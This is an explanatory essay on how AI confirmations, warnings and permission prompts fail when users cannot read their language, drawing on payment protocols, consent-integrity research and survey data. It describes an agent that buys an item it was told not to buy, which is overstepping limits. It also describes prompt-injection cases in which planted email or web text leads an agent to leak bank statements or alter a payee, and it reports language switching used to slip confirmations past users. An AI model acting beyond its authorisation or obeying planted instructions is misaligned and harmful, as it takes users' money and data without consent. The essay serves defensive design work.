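# Why users are exposed when safety or authorisation depends on a language they cannot read

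## What does it mean for a safeguard to depend on the user's language?

Many protections in AI systems consist of text. An assistant warns that two medicines should not be taken together, explains why it will not help with something, lists the data that an app is about to collect, or asks before it spends money. This text protects users only if they understand it, so the safeguard depends on the user's language, meaning any language the user understands well enough to make a decision in. That may not be the language of the phone's settings or of the country. When a system writes or speaks a different language, there is a language gap between it and the user.

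A gap of this kind can spoil a chatbot's answer, but with an agent, an AI system that can act as well as answer, it can cost the user money. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define agents as systems that combine large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with ordinary software so that they can operate external tools. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, explains that a chatbot can only recommend a shirt, while an agent can also order it through the customer's account.

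Suppose an agent has access to a man's email and bank account. It finds an electricity bill for £184, prepares the transfer, and stops to ask whether it should pay that sum to the electricity company today. He presses "Yes" and the agent sends the money. The question and his reply together are a confirmation. The permission the agent takes from that confirmation is an authorisation, which means only that the system treats the permission as sufficient to go ahead.

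Designers have to decide which actions require such a question. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system whose agents browse the web and handle files, leaves the decision to a model, which is instructed to require approval when in doubt and for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, such as sending an email or making a purchase. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, has three settings. At the most cautious, the agent only proposes changes. At the middle one, it works freely inside the user's own project folders but asks before changing anything elsewhere and before submitting any computing job. At the loosest, it never asks. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether models ask when they should, lets a model either act or respond with text that the user has to read: a request for authorisation, a request for missing information, or a refusal.

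Confirmations also protect users from outsiders. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, a document or an email, and the model wrongly follows it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to deal with the night's email. One message tricks the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sharing them with the attacker. In the electricity bill example, planted text might replace the company's account number with a stranger's. OpenAI often designs its agents to pause for confirmation before purchases and emails for this reason. It advises users to check carefully that the action looks right, but a user cannot do this if the confirmation is in a language he cannot read.

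### Four kinds of protective text

Warnings are the most familiar kind of safeguard that depends on the user's language. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor defines them as messages that alert people to act at once to avoid a hazard. When a warning goes unread, the user faces the hazard unprepared, and its writer may still believe the problem is solved.

Patients taking medicine at home often have only the label to guide them, so they can be harmed if they cannot understand it. Research cited in *Pharmaceutical health care and Inuit language communications in Nunavut, Canada* found that patients with limited English were twice as likely as proficient speakers to report harm from a medicine because of trouble understanding the instructions. *Provision of Bilingual Dispensing Labels to Non-Native English Speakers* reports that when patients with limited English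 in the United Kingdom received labels in two languages, 62% of them identified occasions when they had been taking a medicine wrongly, even though the English labels had met the pharmacies' legal duty. The study was exploratory, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

A refusal can also include advice. For example, an assistant asked about a dangerous dose may decline to answer and give the number of a poison helpline. Withholding the answer works in any language, but a user who cannot read the reply misses the helpline number, or perhaps mistakes the refusal for an answer. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, want models to refuse openly when they cannot work reliably in a language, and to suggest a better-supported language or a human who can help. But the users who most need that advice write in languages the model handles badly, so it may reach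 them garbled or in a language they do not read. Often the model does not give the advice at all. When Mukherjee and colleagues tested five leading models on tasks in 203 languages, the models typically attempted more than 94% of the tasks and got far fewer right.

Disclosures tell users what a system is or does without warning of immediate danger. Cranor calls such messages notices and gives privacy policies as an example. When a user connects ChatGPT to another app, OpenAI explains what data it may access, how it may use the data and what could go wrong. A user who cannot read this loses the chance to decide what to share. Nothing visibly fails at that moment, so this loss is probably the hardest to notice.

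Permission requests differ from other safeguards because answering one can change what the system is allowed to do. A user who cannot read a warning is roughly where they would be without one. If they cannot read a permission request and press "Yes" to dismiss it, they lose their veto, and the system gains a permission it did not have before and a record that they granted it.

### The chain behind a confirmation

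A confirmation looks like a single event but takes five steps.

| Step | In the case of the electricity bill | What software usually records |
|---|---|---|
| The system writes a question | A box appears: pay £184 today? | The text |
| The user perceives it | He looks at the box | Little or nothing |
| The user understands it | He grasps the amount, the payee and what "Yes" will do | Nothing |
| The user replies | He presses a button | The reply |
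| The system interprets the reply | "Yes" counts as permission to pay | The decision and the payment |

The reason for separating these steps comes from the study of ordinary conversation. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) discuss a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On their account, Alan had not yet succeeded in asking his question when he first spoke it, because asking requires that the other person understand. They distinguish four states a listener may believe she is in: she did not notice that anyone spoke, she noticed but did not catch the words, she heard the words correctly, or she understood what the speaker meant.

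People in conversation look for positive evidence that they have been understood. Clark and Brennan point out that if people relied only on the absence of complaints, they would often accept things with little justification. The evidence can be a fitting answer or a repetition, as when one person reads out a book's number and the other says it back. A bare "yes" is weak evidence because it fits almost any yes-or-no question, including one that the listener has misread.

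Software usually has only the user's "yes" to rely on. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets out how tools connected to an AI application may put questions to its user. A request for a form contains a mode, a human-readable message and a description of the expected answer, none of which states the message's language. The reply "accept" means that the user "explicitly approved", for example by clicking "OK" or "Confirm". "Decline" means an explicit no. "Cancel" covers everything else, such as closing the window, pressing Escape or a browser failing to load. "Cancel" therefore covers some users who never saw the question, but no reply specifically means "I did not understand". A user who does not understand can safely cancel, but the suggested response is to ask again later, presumably in the same words. Forms can also arrive with default answers filled in, so a user can submit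 a complete and valid form without reading it.

These standards do aim for user understanding. Agent Client Protocol, which adapts the same design, tells applications to show the message so that users understand what the agent wants and why. But it offers the same three replies, none of which indicates whether the user understood. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, makes human confirmation central to its security. Its audit trail records the result, who confirmed, what the confirmation covered and which version of the policy applied.

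Payment systems go furthest in treating a user's reply as proof. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification for AP2, Google's system for purchases by agents, makes a component called the "Trusted Surface" responsible for obtaining informed consent before the user signs. Later checks cover signatures, whether the purchase matches the one approved, and any limits the user set. In a dispute, the signed records can serve as evidence of what the user "saw". Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that works with AP2, describes the same records as evidence of the user's consent, which someone may retrieve months later. But consent requires the user to understand what they saw, and a signature does not show that they did.

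In Luitel's example, a customer tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service can all produce accurate records, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task the customer set. Luitel proposes signed limits that the user approves beforehand and that stay attached to the task, followed by a plain-language receipt. Both would help a great deal in this case, but because both are text, a customer who cannot read them gets a better record of the purchase with little more control over it.

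Software can partly check whether a user sees what is on the screen. On sensitive sites, OpenAI's "Watch Mode" requires the user to keep the page open, and the agent pauses if the user moves away. None of the confirmation systems above has a comparable check for whether the user understands.

### Accidental gaps and gaps that an outsider exploits

Most language gaps are probably accidental. A pharmacy that prints labels only in English doesn't mean to confuse anyone, and the law accepts its labels, but some patients cannot read them. Cranor's framework also allows for deliberate gaps, since it counts malicious attackers, along with technical failures and noise, among the things that can stop a message from arriving as its sender intended. Cranor says security analysts first ask whether an indicator works when no one is attacking it, and then whether it still works when someone is.

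That second question changes the estimate of risk when applied to language. Accidental gaps affect trivial and serious messages alike, but an attacker can target the serious ones by using an existing gap or creating one. Mukherjee and colleagues note that web pages in other languages, faulty translations and prompt injections can all make an agent switch languages. They had seven agents answer exam questions together. Accuracy was 75.0% when all of them used English and 67.5% when the researchers induced each agent to use a different language. The experiment shows that a change of language alone can impair a system's work. It involved no users, so it did not test whether attackers could use such a change to get a harmful confirmation past a person. Even so, how often gaps arise by accident is a poor guide to how often they would arise under attack.

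The remedies differ too. Translating the label solves the pharmacy's problem. Protection against an attacker also depends on which program writes the question, because a model that has followed planted instructions may describe the payment wrongly in any language. AP2 partly addresses this by requiring the Trusted Surface to run on fixed code, without a language model. A designer could also choose that screen's language in advance.

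### Understanding nothing and understanding half

A user who sees an unfamiliar script usually knows that something is wrong. In the British study of medicine labels, patients with limited English often asked someone else to explain, mostly bilingual staff. They could seek help because they had noticed the problem, though doing so was a burden and depended on having someone to ask.

Partial understanding can remove that signal. Clark and Brennan's states apply to parts of a sentence as well as to the whole. Barbara understood the start of Alan's question, knew she had missed the end, and asked. Someone who recognises most of the words may not realise they have missed anything. Suppose the man with the electricity bill reads a little English, and the box also includes a notice that "Yes" will start automatic monthly payments. He recognises the company, the amount and the word "pay". These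 match what he expected, so he has no particular reason to worry about the rest.

Researchers have documented this kind of error in medicine in some detail. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* includes a study of 511 Saudi patients whose labels were in Arabic with English numbers. The mixture led to misunderstanding, but so did complicated instructions and unstated intervals between doses, so it is hard to say how much the English numbers contributed.

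Professionals make the same mistake. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) examines the case of a Mr. Hernandez, who told a triage nurse that he had "fatiga", meaning shortness of breath. The nurse assumed they were communicating well enough without an interpreter and sent him to the part of the emergency department for less urgent cases, where he waited a long time for care.

The best-known case dates from 1980. Michigan Public (2014) recounts that an 18-year-old baseball player named Willie Ramirez arrived in a coma at a hospital in South Florida. His family thought that something he had eaten had made him ill, and they used the Spanish word "intoxicado", which the person interpreting translated as "intoxicated". According to BMJ, doctors diagnosed a deliberate overdose when he had had a brain haemorrhage. He was left quadriplegic and later received a $71 million settlement.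 The word looked familiar, so nobody asked the question that would have exposed the mistake. A single case does not show how common such errors are.

Users who cannot read the language of an approval request need outside help to check what it says, even once they are suspicious. Careless users who know the language can go back and read the request themselves, and clearer design can encourage them to. Translation alone will not prevent careless approvals, because people also approve things without reading them in their own language. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a long line of security research on how badly people judge requests they cannot properly evaluate, and Michael and Roesner note that users who face too many prompts often grant more than they should.

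The case for treating language as a safety problem in its own right therefore rests on three claims: users understand few languages, AI systems produce many, and systems treat displayed text as understood. The protocols for confirmations and payments already give fair support to the third claim. The first two matter only in combination, because a system's ability to write dozens of languages doesn't endanger a user if the system always addresses them in a language they understand.

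## How many languages do people read, and how many do AI systems write?

Most people know only one or two languages, at least in the places with good figures. The strongest evidence comes from the European Union, where interviewers for the European Commission's *Europeans and their languages* (2024) asked 26,523 people aged 15 and over which languages, besides their mother tongue, they spoke well enough to hold a conversation. Of these people, 59% named at least one language, 28% at least two and 11% at least three, while 39% named none. Adding the 31% who named exactly one to the 39% who named none gives 70% who can converse in at most two languages, counting their mother tongue.

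These figures describe whole populations, and people who use AI assistants may know more languages than average. Among Europeans who use the internet every day, 32% can converse in at least two additional languages, compared with 5% of those who never go online. Still, about two thirds of daily internet users can converse in no more than two languages in total.

Language skills vary widely around the average. In Luxembourg, 91% of people can converse in at least two additional languages, compared with 7% in Poland. Only 23% of Europeans who left school by 15 know any additional language, compared with 80% of those who studied until 20 or later. People who struggle to pay their bills most of the time also know fewer languages than people who rarely or never struggle. So language gaps will tend to affect the users who can least afford a mistaken payment.

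### From conversation to reading

Users usually have to read a confirmation, and some people who can converse in a language can't read it well. In an earlier edition of the survey, the European Commission's *Europeans and their Languages* (2012), 54% of respondents said they could hold a conversation in a foreign language, but only 44% said they could read a newspaper or magazine article in one. For English, the figures were 38% and 25%, so by their own account about a third of those who could converse in English could not read an article in it. More Europeans speak English now, but the gap between the two skills has probably not closed.

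Eurostat's *Foreign language skills statistics* comes closer to measuring the skill needed for a legal or technical question. It covers people aged 25 to 64 in 2022, of whom 25.3% knew no foreign language and 37.6% knew one. This looks better than the Commission's result, partly because Eurostat leaves out older people and partly because its lowest level requires only "a few words". The highest level, "proficient", means being able to understand a wide range of demanding texts. Only 27.6% of those who knew a foreign language rated themselves proficient in their best one, which is about 21% of all adults aged 25 to 64.

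Half of Europeans can converse in English, so a designer who wanted a single language for the whole EU would presumably choose it. But most of these speakers learned it as an additional language, and only 27% of those learners, about one European in eight, call their English very good.

The skill a user needs depends on how a question is worded. Someone at Eurostat's middle level, who can follow the essentials of clear language, could probably understand a question about paying £184 to the electricity company today. A sentence explaining that "Yes" also starts automatic monthly payments, and on what terms the customer can stop them, is closer to a demanding text. Shorter, plainer questions would therefore protect more people even if the designer added no languages.

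### How far to trust the answers

All these figures come from people's untested ratings of their own abilities, which can be unsteady. The share of Austrians who said they could converse in another language rose by 16 points to 78% between 2005 and 2012, then fell by 17 points to 61% by 2023. Austrians surely did not learn and then forget languages on that scale. Sampling error in a survey of about 1,000 people is around three points, so most of the swing probably comes from who took part or how they judged themselves. The EU average has moved much less and is more reliable than any one country's figure.

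The Commission's survey covered only citizens of EU countries, and interviewers used the national languages. A Syrian or Indian citizen working in Germany could not have taken part, although recent migrants are among the people most likely to encounter warnings they cannot read.

### The United States and India

US figures cover only people's ability in English. According to USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*, 74.2 million people aged five and over spoke another language at home in 2025, or 22.9% of that age group. Of these, 63.1% said they spoke English "very well", which leaves about 27 million who did not, a little over 8% of the age group. The Migration Policy Institute's *Frequently Requested Statistics on Immigrants and Immigration in the United States* gives 28.9 million for 2024, from the same government survey. About 81% of them were immigrants,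 and the other five million or so had been US citizens since birth.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Detailed Languages Spoken at Home and Ability to Speak English* (2025) explains that people rate how well they speak English as "very well", "well", "not well" or "not at all", and that one member of a household often answers for the others. Researchers count everyone below "very well" as having limited English, which makes the number too high, since many of these people could follow a short warning. The number also misses people who speak only English but can barely read it, because the question is about speaking and goes only to people who speak another language at home. Translation would not help them, though simpler words or having the text read aloud might.

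Even in India, a country with many languages, most people reported knowing only one in the 2011 census. Just over 26% reported a second language, a record high, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *Language Atlas of India, 2011*. Among roughly 520 million Hindi speakers, the share was only 12%, according to census figures that Swarajya took from the *Times of India*. About 32 million Hindi speakers, or 6%, knew English as their second language.

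These census figures are fifteen years old, and they understate how many adults are bilingual. The 2001 census (*Population by Bilingualism, Trilingualism, Age and Sex, Census 2001*) counted every child up to the age of five as knowing only a mother tongue. If the 2011 census did the same, the adult rate was somewhat higher than 26%, but still well short of a majority.

These sources cannot be combined into a reliable world figure. The European survey measures the ability to hold a conversation, the American survey measures spoken English, and the Indian census records the languages that households declare. They also cover different ages and years. A reliable figure would require giving the same reading test in many countries, preferably with texts that resemble real warnings and permission requests.

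### The languages that models write

AI models write far more languages than any of their users read, but it is hard to say how many. Mukherjee and colleagues separate three meanings of "support": the languages a model lists when asked, the languages in which it produces recognisable text, and the languages in which it can do useful work. They report that no major provider publishes a full list for its models, so they asked their five test models, which were current in early 2026, about their language support in 20 different English wordings.

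Over the 20 attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each named 187 languages, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named 18. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick named between 1 and 183, depending on the wording. The researchers then had each model write a sentence in every language it had named, and checked the sentences with language-identification software. Every model's total fell. Llama's fell from 183 to 134, and English was the only language it both named and wrote correctly in all 20 attempts.

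A model may also list far fewer languages than it can write. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked five models for short stories in all 203 of their test languages, most stories came out in the requested language. The models performed fairly similarly, including the one that had listed only 18 languages. With longer texts, they differed mainly in lower-resource languages, which have little digital text for training. The models were also better at reporting that they could write a language than at identifying it from a sample sentence. An assistant that fails to recognise the language a user is writing may also give its warning in the wrong language.

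Even the longest of these lists would leave people out. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Data on Detailed Languages Spoken at Home* (2025) includes more than 500 languages and language groups in the United States alone. Many of their speakers also know English well, so they may still share a language with the assistant.

An assistant's safeguards may not appear in every language its model writes. The company may write a permission screen in advance and translate it into a fixed set of languages, the model may compose the question itself, or the text may come from a connected tool. An assistant could chat fluently in Vietnamese and then show its payment screen in English. USAFacts reports that only 44.4% of people in the United States who speak Vietnamese at home say they speak English "very well". The fluent conversation may make matters worse for the rest by leading them to trust an assistant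 whose most important question they cannot properly read.

### An example with 1,000 users

The numbers in this example are invented. An assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 820 read English well and 180 read it poorly. Thirty users read Finnish, and 25 of those also read English well. Each user receives 100 messages, one of which asks them to approve a £200 payment. In the first case, every message is in English. In the second, the payment request is in Finnish and the other 99 messages are in English.

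| | Everything in English | Payment question in Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Users who cannot properly read the payment question | 180 | 970 |
| Good English readers among them | 0 | 795 |
| Users who can read all 100 messages | 820 | 25 |
| Messages that users cannot properly read, out of 100,000 | 18,000 | 18,790 |
| Payments that depend on an unreadable question | £36,000 | £194,000 |

The share of unreadable messages rises only from 18.0% to 18.8%, so someone checking a random sample would hardly notice the difference. But the amount of money that depends on an unreadable question increases more than fivefold. The last row shows exposure rather than loss, since some users would cancel or ask for help.

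The 180 poor readers of English have the same trouble every day, so the company could identify them by asking one question when they sign up, and they may already have a relative who helps. But the 795 good readers of English have had no trouble with the assistant before, so they have had no reason to arrange help.

With English-only warnings, the 180 users who cannot read English lose the protection of every message, including any about medicines or scams. If the assistant also used Finnish by accident in a random 1% of payment questions, the average number of users unable to read such a question would rise only from 180 to about 188, so the English default would do far more damage than the accidents. An unexpected language becomes the bigger danger when it appears mainly in questions that matter, as it would under attack. These figures don't show how often models switch languages unintentionally,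 or whether automated safety checks work well enough in Finnish to catch a bad payment that the user has missed.

### Why the share of supported languages is a poor measure

Someone who reads 2 of the 187 languages a system supports cannot read the other 99%, but that percentage is not necessarily a good measure of their risk.

This measure can be misleading, though. Suppose an assistant works only in English and then adds 99 languages, including Amharic. For a woman who reads only English, the share of its languages she can read falls from 100% to 1%, but she still receives every message in English and is as safe as before. For a man who reads only Amharic, the share rises only from 0% to 1%, but if the assistant now asks him questions in Amharic, he can understand them for the first time.

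A better measure starts from the consequential questions that a particular user actually receives:

risk = the sum, over all languages, of *p* × *m* × *h*

Here *p* is the share of those questions that appear in a given language, *m* is the chance that the user misunderstands a question in that language, and *h* is the average harm when they do. If the assistant uses only English, then for the man who reads only Amharic, *p* is 1 for English and *m* is close to 1, so his risk is nearly as high as it can be. Once his confirmations arrive in Amharic, *m* is small and so is the risk. Because *m* can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the measure also covers people who partly understand a language.

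The number of supported languages does not appear in the formula, but it has an indirect effect. Supporting more languages makes it more likely that the designer can choose one the user reads, but it also adds languages the user can't read, and a mistake or an attack could cause a question to appear in one of them.

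## When does a "yes" fail to authorise an action?

A misunderstood question does the most harm when a system treats the user's reply as permission. A "yes" authorises an action only if the question the system recorded, the question the user understood, and the action the system carries out all match.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* gives a harmless example of a confirmation. A user tells Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to delete everything on a Saturday. Gemini finds three events, shows their details and asks the user to confirm. Suppose other people have accepted invitations to these events, Gemini asks whether to delete them for everyone invited, and the user says yes.

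| Question recorded | Question understood | Action | Where the mismatch is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete three events for everyone? | Delete three events for everyone? | Deletes three events for everyone | None |
| Delete three events for everyone? | Delete three events for everyone? | Deletes four events for everyone | The action |
| Delete three events from your calendar? | Delete three events for everyone? | Deletes three events for everyone | The record |
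| Delete three events for everyone? | Delete three events from your calendar? | Deletes three events for everyone | The user's understanding |

Suppose a user is asked to approve deleting three listed events on Saturday, and a colleague adds a fourth just before the user says "yes". The system may then delete all four. The user understood the question and the record is accurate, but nobody gave permission for the fourth deletion. Software can prevent this by comparing the question with the action, since it holds both. It has to tie the permission to the three listed events rather than to "Saturday", which is an example of binding.

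Under European payment rules, the code that approves a remote payment must apply only to the amount and payee that the payer sees, and any change to either makes the code invalid (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026, *Approve What, Exactly?*). AI agents often lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents and could measure in eight whether approval was tied to a specific action. In four of those eight, the action could still change after approval.

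A faulty record is harder to notice. Suppose the screen shows an accurate translation, but the log keeps a badly worded original that mentions only the user's own calendar. The user gets what they agreed to, but if a guest later complains, the log makes it look as if the system cancelled the events without permission. An automated check that compares the log with the action might also block a deletion the user wanted.

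A language gap typically causes the last mismatch. A user who recognises "delete" and "three events" but not "for everyone" agrees to remove the events from their own calendar, and the system cancels them for all the attendees. The action matches the record, so the software detects no error.

The three will never match in every detail, because hardly anyone knows everything a program is about to do. A reasonable test is whether the difference would have changed the user's answer. Missing those words does no harm if the user meant to cancel on the guests anyway, but a user who was expecting the guests for lunch would have said no.

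### Why a conversation record cannot show understanding

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) shows that Gemini could count a user's "yes" as permission even when the question was in a language the user did not know. Google confirmed a mitigation in November 2025.

No check can reliably detect a failure of understanding from the conversation alone. In the invented example of 1,000 users, 970 could not properly read a payment question in Finnish. Suppose all 1,000 press "Yes". Their records of the question, reply and payment are identical apart from names and times. A check that reads only the question and the reply must therefore either accept all the payments, including 970 that the users probably did not understand, or refuse them all, including 30 that the users did understand. A more capable model would face the same choice, because the text does not show which users understood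 the question.

A longer record of the user's messages helps somewhat, because a check could flag a sudden question in Finnish if the user has written only in English for months. But this relies on a guess about which languages the user knows. Of the 30 people who read Finnish, 25 also read English well, and the check would wrongly flag any who always write to the assistant in English. It would also miss cases where someone who writes in Finnish every day misreads a Finnish sentence about recurring charges. To do better, the system needs a list of the languages the user reads, so that it can at least repeat a critical question in one of them.

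Asking users whether they understood is unreliable, because people are bad at judging this. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau, Geipel and colleagues had Mandarin speakers say ambiguous phrases such as "What have you been up to?", each time trying to convey one of four possible meanings. Then 120 Americans who knew no Chinese listened to recordings and tried to pick the intended meaning. They were right 35% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%, but they believed they were right 65% of the time. Their confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it was correct.

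A related language makes this overconfidence worse. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026) describes a similar experiment with Italians who had never learned Spanish. When listening to Spanish, they believed they had chosen correctly 80% of the time but were right 40% of the time. With a distant Chinese dialect, the figures were 54% and 26%. Native Spanish speakers overestimated themselves even more, believing they were right 89% of the time when they were right 42% of the time.

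In both experiments, listeners had a translation of each phrase in front of them, so the results are about how well people recognise a speaker's intention. They may not apply to the literal meaning of a written question. They are still a good reason to distrust a button marked "I understand", because users may press it most confidently when the language merely looks familiar.

People also say yes to questions they know they have not understood. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Common difficulties facing Aboriginal witnesses* describes "gratuitous concurrence", in which a witness agrees with a questioner to placate them. It quotes the linguist Diana Eades, who explains that a "yes" from a speaker of Aboriginal English often does not mean that they agree, and that they may not have followed the question. An Australian federal court recognised the practice in a civil case in 2022, according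 to the University of New England's *Dr Diana Eades*. These witnesses face a person with some power over them, and it is unclear whether anyone feels the same pressure from a phone. But a user who wants to dismiss a dialog box also has a reason to agree without understanding it.

A "yes" can be weak evidence of authorisation even when the user can read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In an experiment the company commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

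Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers were also not risking their own projects, so real users may be more careful. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, which suggests that they pay more attention to some questions than to others. But many products still ask constantly. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in mid-2026, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and they found no way to give approval in advance.

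### Why spoken replies are more ambiguous than buttons

A button's label can state the action it authorises, such as "Delete for everyone", and the software links the button to a specific question. With a spoken "yes", the system has to infer from the conversation which question the user is answering, if any. People also say "yes" to show that they are listening, or to someone else in the room.

Buttons can also separate different kinds of permission. Some of the systems Michael and Roesner surveyed offer a choice such as "Always", "Once" or "Never". A bare "yes" does not distinguish "Always" from "Once", and the difference could matter a great deal for payments.

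Speech also makes it harder for a user to recover from a misunderstanding. Someone unsure about a written question can reread it, look up a word or show the screen to a relative. A spoken question is over within seconds, and the assistant then waits for an answer, often while the user is cooking or driving.

Lau and colleagues describe how a man named Y. Bassok phoned a travel agent to reserve a ticket. The agent asked for his first initial and last name. He said "Y", and she replied, "Because we need it for the reservation." He realised she had heard "why", explained that Y was his initial, and spelled out his surname as B-A-S-S-O-K. She said OK and sent a ticket for Y. Bass, apparently having heard the last two letters as "OK". Both spoke the same language, and he had already corrected one mistake, but the second went unnoticed because her reply sounded like a normal confirmation.

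Kodathala and colleagues point out that when an agent asks its user in a chat window to "reply yes to continue", the agent writes the question, and anyone who can write in that conversation can answer it. A separate approval screen outside the agent's control avoids both problems.

A labelled button determines which question the system will apply the reply to, but a user who cannot read the label may not understand that question. A voice assistant could get some of the same benefit by asking for a fuller reply, such as "delete them for everyone", which fits far fewer questions than "yes". This would work best in the user's own language, since people can repeat a foreign phrase without knowing what it means.

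### From digital signatures to consent integrity

Engineers met a similar problem when they designed digital signatures. A digital signature is a number computed from a document's exact data using a person's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and any change to the data makes it invalid. But people decide whether to sign by looking at a screen, while the signature applies to the underlying data. If the screen doesn't match the data, a person can validly sign something they never saw.

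The requirement that the document a person sees match the one they sign became known as "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). Scheibelhofer (2001), in *What You See Is What You Sign*, proposed a trustworthy way to display documents both to the signer and to whoever checks the signature later. Josang and Alfayyadh, in *Robust WYSIWYS*, explain that a fault or tampering in the computer could wrongly make someone liable for a document or wrongly free them from liability.

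Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues argue in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that "what you see is what you sign" cannot be literally true, because a signer never sees the bits that the key signs, only one of several possible representations of them. An English sentence and a Finnish sentence can both accurately represent the same payment, so a display can match the data and still be useless to a signer who cannot read its language.

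Designers of banking systems and of the small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys adopted trusted displays to prevent malware from showing the customer one payment while sending another. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes how the transaction details travel directly from a secure chip to a screen, bypassing the ordinary software where malware could alter them.

Weng applies this idea to AI agents and calls the resulting property "consent integrity". It has four conditions:

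- Truthful rendering: a trusted program outside the agent describes the action, working from the action itself and ignoring the agent's account of it.
- Faithfulness: the description includes every fact that matters for security, such as whether the action sends data elsewhere or destroys something permanently.
- A trusted path: the description reaches the user, and the reply comes back, through a channel where the agent cannot alter the display or answer for the user.
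- Binding to execution: no other action can run under that approval.

In the calendar example, a separate program would read the pending deletion and find that it affects the guests. It would show this on a screen that the agent cannot change and, after a "yes", allow only that deletion. The recorded question would then match the action.

This is harder with agents than with banking. The agent normally writes the description of its own action, so if someone has manipulated the agent, the description is unreliable too. The trusted program also has to work out what the action means. Most people can understand a payment's payee and amount, but a programming agent issues computer commands whose effects may be obscure even to a specialist.

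### What the prototype cost

Weng built a partial prototype for programming agents. It describes commands and binds approvals to them, but it assumes, rather than provides, a trusted path that an agent cannot act without passing through. No program can work out the effect of every possible command, so when the prototype cannot explain a command, it marks the command as impossible to inspect and asks the user, rather than presenting it as safe.

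This caution leads to many questions. Weng tested the prototype on 28,798 commands from a public catalogue of everyday examples. It marked 87.0% of them as impossible to inspect, mostly because they used tools that were not on its trusted list. Only 4.1% of the commands passed without a question.

Adding tools to the trusted list would reduce the questions but let more harmful commands through. On a separate set of 1,330 commands that misuse common tools, the prototype already let 10.0% pass without a warning, all through trusted tools. Weng concludes that a design of this kind can balance the two errors but cannot avoid both.

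The 87.0% may overstate the burden in daily use because a catalogue counts rare and common commands equally. Programmers mostly repeat the common ones, which a designer could add to the list first. But even a much lower figure would mean frequent interruptions, and Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands more often as they saw more prompts. A message that a command cannot be inspected also gives the user very little basis for a decision, in any language.

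Actions on web pages are easier to describe. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built consent integrity into a working browser. Their card shows the recipient, amount and destination, taken from the form the agent is about to submit, in a part of the browser that the web page cannot alter. The browser checks the action again just before sending it. In their tests, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no confirmation, 72% with an ordinary confirmation and never with the card. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without confirmation.

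Those tests used a fixed rule in place of a human user, and the rule refused every action that the card marked as higher-risk. The result is good evidence that the card identified the harmful actions, but it does not show that a person would have read or understood the card.

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card that a trusted program had written. Language models can read dozens of languages, though, so they are poor substitutes for a user who cannot read the language involved.

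### A faithful display that the user cannot read

Consent integrity does not guarantee understanding. Weng states that the mechanism provides "fidelity of presentation, not comprehension", and leaves comprehension to future studies with people. A truthful question in Finnish could therefore meet all four conditions for a user who reads no Finnish. The display would match the action and the approval would apply only to that action, but the user would not know what they had approved.

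Other technical safeguards have the same limit. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposed standard for controlling high-risk actions, ties each action to a recorded intention but does not establish that the record captures what the person meant. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, the user's phone signs each approval. Like AP2's signed records, the signature does not show that the user understood the action, and unless the page displayed the action accurately, it does not show that they saw it either.

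Still, consent integrity makes the language problem easier to solve. As with AP2's payment screen, a fixed program writes the question, so the designer can choose its language in advance. Weng lists only six kinds of security fact that a description has to include, so professional translators could prepare the standard sentences beforehand, which they could not do for every question an agent might invent.

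Even in a language the user reads well, a truthful description may leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The request is accurate but does not mention that the file contains the individual invoices.

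The study tested several ways of presenting such requests to 80 volunteers. With a conventional prompt, they scored 57.1% for comprehension and approved 55.0% of the requests they should have refused. The best design quoted the user's original restriction, showed the exact action and stated the combined effect in plain words. Comprehension rose to 81.7% and unsafe approvals fell to 24.2%. But the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and volunteers approved slightly fewer harmless requests.

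Most of the improvement came from providing more information. Comprehension was already 76.7% with a full log in time order that contained the same facts as the best design. Only 20 people used each design, so the remaining difference could be due to chance. Half of the requests were harmful, far more than in ordinary use, which probably kept the volunteers alert.

Quoting the user's restriction word for word also helps when there is a language gap, because at least one line on the screen is then in a language the user can write, even if the statement of what the agent is about to do is not.

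## What does the law require when a person consents in a language they barely know?

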